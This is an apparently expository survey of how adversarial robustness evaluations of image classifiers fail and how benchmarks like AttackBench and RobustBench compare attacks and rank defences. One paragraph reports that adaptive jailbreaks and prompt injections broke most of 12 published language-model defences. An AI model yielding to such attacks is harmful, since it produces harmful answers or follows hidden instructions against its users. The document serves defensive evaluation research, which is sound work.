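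A minimum-norm attack has no limit on perturbation size, so it should find an adversarial example for every image. But *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) reports 86.2% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 as a success for a defence. The defence gives every class a second output and adds the two probabilities to make the final prediction. The attack stops when the second output for the true class overtakes the first, which isn't a misclassification. The high accuracy is therefore evidence that the attack failed, not that the model is robust. A fairer test would attack the summed probabilities.

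The gradient-free check relies on a similar argument. An attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them, so knowing them can't make the best possible attack weaker. If a gradient-free attack does better, the gradient attack wasn't close to the best one.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test for whether an attack is too weak. They modify the defended network slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist for each input, and then run the original attack on it. If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that break the defences passed. The test doesn't require a stronger attack for comparison, but because it uses a modified network, an attack could pass it and still miss adversarial examples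 in the original.

### Six failures and their repairs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six automatic indicators, each with a suggested repair.

| Failure | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Stochastic or noisy gradients | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws (EOT) |
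| Discarded success | The last point isn't adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
| No convergence | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Non-adaptive attack | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Bad local minimum | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

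Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5 to 1, and the last ten steps lower it from 1.1 to 1. Those steps account for 0.1 of the total drop of 4, or 2.5%, so the convergence indicator flags a failure. But if the gradient is zero from the start, the loss never changes and this indicator doesn't flag the failure, so it isn't enough on its own.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradients on a few images first, because running a full attack on useless gradients wastes computation. After running the attack, they recommend checking for discarded successes, lack of convergence and a non-adaptive attack. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators explains why, the next step is to run it on a few images without a perturbation budget.

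They tested this procedure on seven defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images per model. The APGD column gives the better of two Auto-PGD runs, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss.

| Defence | Main problem | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated outputs | 95% | 0% | 1% |
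| k-WTA | Rugged loss, discarded successes | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Random changes to the image | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Small gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack left out the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | No convergence, stuck in a class for rejected images | 75% | 2% | 3% |

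APGD adjusts its own step size, so its results suggest how much an attack can gain from better tuning. On four defences, it did about as well as the repaired attack. On the other three, it left robust accuracy at 12% to 51%, because no step-size rule can remove randomness, smooth a rugged loss or account for a missing component. The choice of loss also mattered. APGD left defensive distillation at 99% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, and Turning a Weakness into a Strength at 68% with DLR.

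The repaired attack on k-WTA still triggered two indicators, so the remaining 9% robust accuracy is probably too high. The attack averaged over 2,000 random points, while Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 to reduce the robust accuracy of their k-WTA models to almost zero.

All seven evaluations triggered at least one indicator, but Pintor and colleagues chose flawed evaluations on purpose. To check for false alarms, they also tested an undefended model and an adversarially trained one, with robust accuracies of 0% and 48%. Neither triggered any indicator, though two models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

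The indicator for a bad local minimum is harder to interpret. When Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a budget on six other published robust models, it failed on at least some of the ten images tested for each. Their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that all six evaluations were unreliable, because an attack without a budget can get stuck far from the original image even if it works well within 8/255. They also didn't show that repairing the attack lowered any of the six robust accuracies.

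### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed a training method (ALP) that penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of an adversarial version of it. They claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started with the original evaluation code and changed only the number of PGD steps. Accuracy fell significantly when they increased it from 20 to 100. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model choose the attacker's target class for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

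Plots of the loss around test images were sometimes bumpier for the ALP model than for a normally trained one. PGD needed more steps on the ALP model but eventually reduced both models to roughly 0% accuracy, so ALP had slowed the search for adversarial examples without making them rarer.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for these models but said their published figures came from other models, which they hadn't released. The drop from 27.9% to 0.6% is therefore not a comparison of two attacks on the same model.

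In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) made that comparison on three datasets. They also tested two less compute-intensive methods from the same paper. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unperturbed images more alike, and logit squeezing keeps the logits small. They attacked each model first using PGD with default settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with many restarts.

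| Model | Default PGD | More and longer steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

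The default PGD settings were too weak because the steps could not carry a pixel across its whole permitted range. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, that range is 0.6 wide, but 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4. The stronger attack took 200 steps of about 0.2. On the other two datasets, with a budget of 16/255, Mosbach and colleagues went from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255.

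On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues ran the attack with 10,000 restarts. This lowered the robust accuracy of logit squeezing by another 34 points, but that of the adversarially trained model by less than five. With 10,000 independent runs, an attack has a 95% chance of finding an error even if each run has only a 0.03% chance of success. An evaluation that stopped after ten or twenty restarts could still have considerably overestimated the robustness of logit squeezing.

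ALP may still add a little robustness. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with ALP had 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the better of two adversarially trained models without ALP had 7.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, adding ALP to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 test images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the larger gains come from real robustness or only from a loss surface that is harder to search.

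### Ensemble everything everywhere

Changing the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts was enough to reveal ALP's weakness, but a more recent defence also required changes to the function under attack. Ensemble everything everywhere, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, without adversarial training.

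The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds random noise to them. The network processes all the copies together, and a separate small classifier reads the features at each of several layers. A function called CrossMax then combines their logits in three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract the highest logit, so that the layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score across the layers.
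3. For each class, return the third-highest of the resulting scores.

This prevents a single overconfident layer from deciding the prediction. It probably also makes the gradient less useful, because each class's final score depends directly on only a few layers' scores, and which layers those are can change suddenly.

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked from a blank image with no limit on the perturbation's size, the resulting image looked like the target class. Robust models often have this property, so it was a reason to expect real robustness. The result also suggested that attacks could follow the gradients, at least over large distances.

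Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024) first ran the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. The original attack found only 60% of the adversarial examples that were certain to exist. Plots of the loss also had sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when the researchers fixed or averaged out the randomness.

They then trained the defence with its official code and built a stronger attack. Each row that begins with "plus" adds a change to the row above. The figures are averages over ten runs on 100 test images.

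| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus further tuning and the loss by Carlini and Wagner | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

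For the fourth row, Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the model without CrossMax and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. This lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, more than any other single change to PGD. The images were adversarial examples for the full defence too, but PGD hadn't found them using the full defence's own gradients.

The fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is between 61.8% and 10.9%, because the claimed 72% came from larger models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released. The 10.9% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The experiment also shows that gradients can produce recognisable images without leading an attack to the nearest misclassified input.

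The first version of the re-evaluation had its own error. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's result instead of from the original image. The total perturbation could therefore be up to ten times too large, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort found the bug. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the full defence, which is a sensible precaution for any attack.

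### Why passing the checks is not proof

An attack can pass the usual checks and still miss the nearest error. In the earlier example with two rival classes, the attack reaches class A's boundary at a distance of 2, four times as far as class B's at 0.5. It still succeeds when the budget is unlimited, more steps don't change the result, and it returns its best point. Random starts within 0.1 of the original input and a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from nearby scores don't reveal the closer boundary either, because they all lead to A's.

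A failed minimum-norm attack is especially hard to tell from a robust model. The attack usually still finds an input that the model misclassifies, so the only sign of failure is that it overestimates the smallest adversarial perturbation.

For example, Mosbach and colleagues also tested logit squeezing on MNIST with SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates gradients from the loss at random nearby points. SPSA left robust accuracy at 54.1%, lower than the 70.6% under default PGD, so comparing the two would have shown that the default settings were too weak. But a single run of PGD with better settings gave 39.0%. Because this is below SPSA's result, comparing only these two attacks would have revealed no problem, even though the true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%.

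Running more attacks helps only if they fail for different reasons. AutoAttack combines several attacks, but it overestimated the robust accuracy of Ensemble everything everywhere by 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The defence's randomness and its CrossMax aggregation can mislead any attack that follows the defence's own gradients. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may lower robust accuracy even if none of their indicators detects a failure. They compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none, so proving robustness requires a verifier.

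Plots of an attack's progress aren't proof either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded the loss and gradients during PGD on two models adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The average loss curves were similar, although robust accuracy differed by 60 points. The paper concludes that loss curves can't reliably measure robustness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support it. The paper shows the loss curves for a budget of 0.1, where the two models have similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%), so we would expect similar curves. The 60-point gap occurs at a budget of 0.2.

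The two models had similar measured robustness, but their gradients differed greatly in stability. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for one model and 0.20 for the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This suggests that unstable gradients alone don't show that an attack has failed. The evidence is weak, however, because the study used one small network design and one dataset of clothing images, and it didn't run a stronger attack to rule out gradient masking.

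Weak attacks have also made defences for language models look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 defences against jailbreaks, which make a model produce harmful answers, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

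## Comparing attacks under the same query budget

The papers that introduce attacks are a poor guide to choosing one for measuring a model's robustness. Most report that their own attack beats earlier ones, but each research team chose the conditions for its own comparison. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that these comparisons differ in their models, measures and implementations, and in how much computation each attack may use.

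Changing only the measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack P finds perturbations of size 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on three images, and attack Q finds 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Q has the smaller median, 0.4 against 0.5. Q also succeeds on more images when perturbations are limited to 0.45, with two successes against one. But when the limit is 0.6, P succeeds on all three images and Q on only two.

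Attacks given the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation, because some need more queries per step, and restarts and searches over a penalty weight multiply the total.

### How AttackBench runs the attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) runs attacks on the same models and images with the same query limit. It leaves each attack's code unchanged and puts the model inside a wrapper that counts every forward and backward pass for each image. The limit is 2,000 passes, enough for 1,000 steps of an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step.

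Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient whatever the attack submits, so the attack can keep running without crashing but can't make further progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack has tried. This fixes the "discarded success" failure, so an implementation that returns its last point instead of its best one may do worse in ordinary use than in the benchmark.

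Fixed-budget attacks don't look for the smallest perturbation, so Cinà and colleagues run them ten times per image with different values of ε. They halve ε after a success and double it after a failure until they have one value that works and one that doesn't, then use the remaining runs for a binary search between the two. In ℓ2, for example, the search starts at ε = 1. If the attack succeeds there and fails at 0.5, the eight remaining runs narrow the interval to about 0.002. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

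The benchmark includes five CIFAR-10 models:

- an undefended network
- a certified defence
- a network trained to be less confident on adversarial examples
- the k-WTA defence, whose gradients are misleading
- an adversarially trained network with data augmentation

The four ImageNet models are one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. The attacks run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images. An attack succeeds if it makes the model predict any wrong label.

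Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original code. Of the implementations, 6 were for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. On ImageNet they ran only 35, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. They kept the default settings for every attack except the Carlini and Wagner attack (CW), whose search over penalty weights they shortened to fit the query budget.

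### The optimality score

The score compares an attack's robustness curve with the curve of the attack frontier, which consists of the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on clean images, and let ε0 be the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Write A for the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε0, and A* for the area under the frontier's curve. Then

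score = (ρ·ε0 − A) / (ρ·ε0 − A*)

An attack that finds no adversarial perturbations leaves the curve flat at ρ, so A equals ρ·ε0 and the score is 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

The areas are easier to interpret image by image. With N images, an image whose distance is d raises the curve by 1/N from a budget of 0 up to d, so it adds d/N to the area, or ε0/N if d is larger than ε0. Subtracting the area from ρ·ε0 leaves (ε0 − d)/N for each correctly classified image, or zero if d exceeds ε0. The score is therefore

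score = Σ max(ε0 − d, 0) / Σ (ε0 − d*)

where d* is the frontier's distance and both sums run over the correctly classified images. For the two attacks above, the largest frontier distance is 0.6, so ε0 = 0.6.

| Image | P's distance | Q's distance | Frontier | P's term | Q's term | Frontier's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
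| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

P scores 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and Q scores 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The third image affects neither score because its frontier distance is ε0. Q's result of 0.9 counts the same as a complete failure, which is a reason to read the score together with the success rate.

The most robust image in the test set also determines the scale. If we add a fourth image on which both attacks find a distance of 3, ε0 becomes 3 and the scores rise to 99% for P and 94% for Q, although neither attack has improved on the first three images. Cinà and colleagues want the score to penalise attacks less on robust models, since these are harder to attack, but a single unusually robust image can have the same effect. An attack that scores 95% on one model and 85% on another therefore didn't necessarily come closer to the smallest perturbations on the first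 model.

The overall score, given as a percentage, is the average over all models for a dataset.

### Which attacks came out ahead

This table gives the two best attacks for each norm.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
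| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 | targeted APGD, 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | targeted APGD, 99.2 | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2 |

Only σ-zero has a clear lead. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks are within about two points of each other, a gap too small to rank them with five models.

Although APGD is a fixed-budget attack and its queries were split among ten runs, it tied with the best minimum-norm attack in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and beat all of them in ℓ∞. Minimum-norm attacks therefore don't necessarily find smaller perturbations than a good fixed-budget attack with a search over ε.

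Attacks with the same query limit can still differ in running time. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the original APGD took two and a half times as long as DDN in ℓ2. The version in AdvLib, a library by two of the benchmark's authors, took about the same time as DDN. AdvLib can use a different ε for each image in a batch, which the other libraries can't. The fastest ℓ0 attack, VFGA, stops early and needed only about 400 queries per image on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, it found adversarial examples for 64% of the images.

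An average over models also hides large differences. ALMA had the highest ℓ2 score on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model (98.4) and tied for the highest on the undefended one (98.9). But it scored 37.6 on k-WTA, and its average of about 76 kept it out of the top five.

FAB is an even more extreme case. In ℓ∞, it scored between 96.6 and 98.4 on four of the CIFAR-10 models and 0.6 on k-WTA. Without k-WTA, its average would be 97.8 instead of 78.3, which would put it third. FAB made k-WTA misclassify 99.9% of the images, but with much larger perturbations than other attacks found, so its success rate doesn't reveal the problem. Cinà and colleagues included k-WTA deliberately, to test attacks on a model with masked gradients. The result matters for evaluating a new defence, where one should want an attack that copes with such a model, but it gives little reason to avoid FAB on ordinary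 adversarially trained models.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The table compares versions of the same attack. Two of the scores, for APGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in ℓ2 and for FMN in Foolbox, are averages of the results for individual models.

| Attack | Dataset and norm | Better version | Worse version |
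|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
| APGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | original, 92.9 | ART, 71.5 |
| APGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | original, 97.5 | ART, 77.5 |
| FMN | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |
| APGD | ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9 | original, 36.2 |
| APGD | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0 | original, 39.1 |

Cinà and colleagues attribute ART's result to its default of five random initialisations per run, whereas the original uses one. If all five starts take 100 steps, a single value of ε uses 1,000 queries, so the limit allows only two values instead of ten. In ℓ1, where the search begins at ε = 10, the attack could then try only 10 and 5. ART's version still found an adversarial example for 98.8% of the images, so a user who looked only at the success rate would not notice the problem.

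This explanation is convincing, but the initialisations may not be the only difference. The same default lowered ART's score by only about 20 points in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, compared with 65 in ℓ1. The original is also a variant of APGD designed for ℓ1, while Cinà and colleagues list ART's version simply as APGD. The low score also depends on the query limit, since without one the five starts would only add computation.

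For the ImageNet results, Cinà and colleagues note that the original APGD uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss. They didn't run either version with the other's loss, so the cause is unconfirmed. A gap of 60 points seems large for a change of loss, especially in ℓ2, where Croce and Hein found that the loss made little difference on robust models. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the original with cross-entropy did slightly better than AdvLib's version with DLR. Cinà and colleagues' table of leading attacks also contradicts their ImageNet results, because it lists the two versions as performing similarly there in ℓ2.

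Some implementations use more queries than they need. The original FAB and ART's CW compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, although one backward pass through the difference would give the same result. A step with one forward pass then takes three queries instead of two, so 2,000 queries allow 666 steps instead of 1,000.

The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) had the most surprising results. Foolbox's version succeeded on only 38% of the CIFAR-10 images in ℓ1 and ℓ2 and on 43% in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, it made no backward passes on three of the five models. Its success rates on those models (5.4%, 61.1% and 34.6%) almost exactly match the shares of clean images they misclassify, so it had found hardly any adversarial examples. It probably used its queries looking for a misclassified starting point. In ℓ∞, it did run on the confidence-calibrated model, where it succeeded on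 92% of the images and scored 90.7. Its low ranking is therefore weak evidence about the BB algorithm itself, which came close to FMN or beat it in several of Pintor and colleagues' comparisons.

The scores near the bottom of the ranking are also less reliable than those at the top. In ℓ2, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it can only have succeeded on images the models already misclassified. By the formula, its score should be 0, but the paper's appendix gives scores from 56 to 71. Their average of 63 is higher than the 40.6 of Foolbox's DeepFool, which succeeded on 98.6% of the images. For BB in ℓ1, the main table gives a score of 38, but the scores for the five models average about 24. The leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so errors in how the benchmark handles failures should affect them much less.

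Cinà and colleagues also list five programming problems:

- The original BB code crashes if its initialisation doesn't produce a misclassified input for every image.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes in ℓ1 because the code has no case for that norm.
- ART's version of JSMA, an early ℓ0 attack, has no untargeted mode.
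- Foolbox's FMN crashes in ℓ0 during the projection.

Users notice a crash, so it does less harm than a silent error. ART's APGD and Foolbox's FMN run to the end and return valid adversarial examples, but these are much too far from the original images. Cinà and colleagues advise checking an implementation before using it. One way is to compare its distances with known distances from the original code on the same model and images.

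### What the leading attacks have in common

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient or choose the best step within a ball of fixed size. The attacks that ranked first also all reduce their step size during the run, which led the researchers to conclude that shrinking the steps helps attacks find better solutions.

The ranking can't establish this, because the attacks differ in many other ways, including their loss, their starting point and how they control the perturbation's size. There are also counterexamples. BIM and its close relative PGD use fixed steps, yet they came third and fourth in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, with scores of 94.6 and 93.2. DeepFool rescales its gradient, and BB restricts its steps to a ball and shrinks them, but both rank near the bottom (BB perhaps only because of its implementation). The AdvLib and Foolbox versions of FMN have the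 same features on paper, but their scores are 37 points apart in ℓ2.

Experiments that change one component at a time are better evidence of whether that component helps. Such experiments support both σ-zero's gradient rescaling and APGD's step-size rule, but the gain from the step-size rule was much smaller than many of the differences between libraries.

### A reference from the pool and settings by default

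An attack that matched the best result in the pool on every image would score 100%, even if every attack had missed smaller adversarial perturbations. Marro and Lombardi's exact solutions showed that the smallest perturbation found by several attacks can still be larger than the true minimum.

The pool is also less varied than its size suggests, since many of the 102 implementations are versions of the same attack. For ℓ0, it had only six implementations of five attacks, so the "top five" includes every attack tested. σ-zero's score of 98.4 mostly shows that it beat four other attacks on nearly every image. Those four did not include Sparse-PGD, which slightly outperformed σ-zero in one fixed-budget comparison.

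Running each attack with its default settings avoids selective tuning and matches what many users do. But it favours attacks whose defaults suit the models and the query limit. Cinà and colleagues chose a limit of 2,000 queries, enough for about 1,000 steps, partly because that number of steps was already common. They cited the papers that introduced DDN, ALMA and FMN, among others. CW was designed for far longer searches, and with nine penalty weights it would have only about 111 steps for each.

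Tuning might change the attacks' ranking as well as their scores. Mura and colleagues made FMN stronger by searching for better settings, but AttackBench doesn't measure how much the other attacks would gain from a similar search. Its ranking is therefore best read as a comparison of the implementations as released.

Cinà and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also helped to create σ-zero, DDN, ALMA and FMN. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the code is public, but independent runs with other models would be valuable. They acknowledge that because the models and test images are public, someone could tune an attack to the benchmark or even store the answers in the attack's code. They suggest a hidden test set as a safeguard.

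The benchmark keeps the distances found for each image, so new attacks can join the ranking without rerunning the old ones. If a new attack finds smaller perturbations, the frontier moves and the scores of the older attacks change. The public leaderboard seems to have grown slowly, if at all. In September 2025, the project page by Cinà, Rony, Pintor and their co-authors still gave the original totals of 20 attacks and 102 implementations. Scionis and colleagues adopted the score in 2026, under the name Attack Optimality Index, in their work on combining attacks into ensembles.

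## How model rankings depend on the attack and the perturbation budget

A weak attack overestimates robustness more for some models than for others, so it can rank models in the wrong order. Croce and Hein re-evaluated 25 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two highest published robust accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9% under stronger attacks, which put those models 17th and 22nd. A fair ranking therefore needs strong attacks on every model. Researchers disagree about whether the ranking should use a single perturbation budget or the whole robustness curve.

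### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks they built so that anyone could test a model without tuning. It runs the attacks in a fixed order at one perturbation budget. Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust if all four fail.

| Attack | Runs per image | Queries if every run fails | Models on which it beat the published evaluation | Largest gap to the best attack |
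|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,700 | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 1 run | 5,000 | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The last two columns come from a test on 49 models without random components. They show why AutoAttack needs more than one attack. APGD with cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 model at 89.5% robust accuracy, while targeted APGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that improve the loss. It was weak on most CIFAR-10 models but strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models.

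AutoAttack needs far more computation on robust models than on weak ones, because it makes about 9,700 queries per image when every attack fails but at most 200 when the first attack succeeds.

For 48 of the 49 models, the full AutoAttack ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

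### The case for one budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, the only budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞.

Croce and colleagues took these budgets from the literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same under every permitted perturbation. A changed prediction is then clearly an error, which is less certain for larger perturbations. The leaderboard also tests models under the kind of perturbation they were trained to resist. Croce and colleagues cite a critique that faulted an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing models outside the conditions of their training and with excessively large perturbations.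 A model trained for 8/255 was not trained to resist perturbations of 24/255, so its failure at that size is weak evidence about whether the training method works.

A standard test also has to be reliable without adjustment, so RobustBench restricts which models it accepts. The current documentation by Croce and colleagues still lists three conditions:

- The model's gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general.
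- The forward pass must not involve randomness.
- The forward pass must not contain an optimisation loop.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the model's weights, which the maintainers use to repeat the evaluation. They may temporarily accept an entry without the weights, but mark it as unverified.

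AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks have run. Croce and colleagues introduced this rule after testing a k-WTA model, on which Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.5%, which fell to 7.4% when Square Attack was run with 30 restarts instead of one.

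Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can submit the result through a template. The leaderboard keeps the AutoAttack figure, shows the best known robust accuracy in a separate column, and adds a note saying which attack produced it. It ranks models by the best known figure. In April 2026, this changed the position of several CIFAR-10 models near the top of the RobustBench ℓ∞ list:

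| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Rank by AutoAttack alone | Listed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1 | 2 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3 | 7 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 5 | 16 |

APGD with BPDA was the better attack on the MeanSparse models. For Stable Neural ODE, the better attack was to run APGD on the model the defence was built from and test the resulting images on the defence.

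Only five of the 99 entries have a best known figure more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's, so the standard test seems adequate for most of them. But four of those five are among the top 16. This is to be expected, because a model that AutoAttack overestimates moves up the list, and researchers have more reason to attack models near the top. For the same reasons, an AutoAttack figure is least trustworthy for the model in first place.

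### The case for the whole curve

In their July 2026 preprint, Scionis and colleagues argue against ranking models at a single perturbation budget, because one model can be more robust at small budgets and another at large ones. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close its result is to the best that known attacks can achieve, and that it doesn't let users trade accuracy for computation.

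The evaluation covered 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 (C1 to C20) and 10 for ImageNet (I1 to I10), using 1,000 images for each. Model rankings can change with the perturbation budget. In ℓ2, for example, C19 has 70.3% robust accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for C9, but C9 leads at larger budgets. C19 was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, while C9 was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together.

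A single run of AutoAttack tests only one budget, so it can't show whether two models' robustness curves cross. At a budget where the attack fails on half of the images, AutoAttack uses about 5,000 queries per image, so running it at ten budgets spread over the curve would take roughly 50,000. Scionis and colleagues therefore use minimum-norm attacks.

### Building ensembles for a query limit

The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGDmin. Each attack can have a base run and up to nine targeted runs against the most likely wrong classes. All except ALMA and DDN can also have up to five random restarts. A run lasts at most 500 steps, or 1,000 queries.

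Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models to decide how to divide a fixed number of queries among these runs. They used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best immediate choice at every step:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider giving each run more queries, in multiples of 100.
3. For each option, calculate how much it would raise the average optimality score (how closely the combined result approaches the attack frontier) and divide by the number of queries added.
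4. Choose the option with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the queries run out or no option helps.

An option that adds 0.4 points for 200 queries beats one that adds 1 point for 1,000, because it adds more points per query. The algorithm doesn't have to rerun the attacks for every option, because the researchers saved each run's best distance every ten queries.

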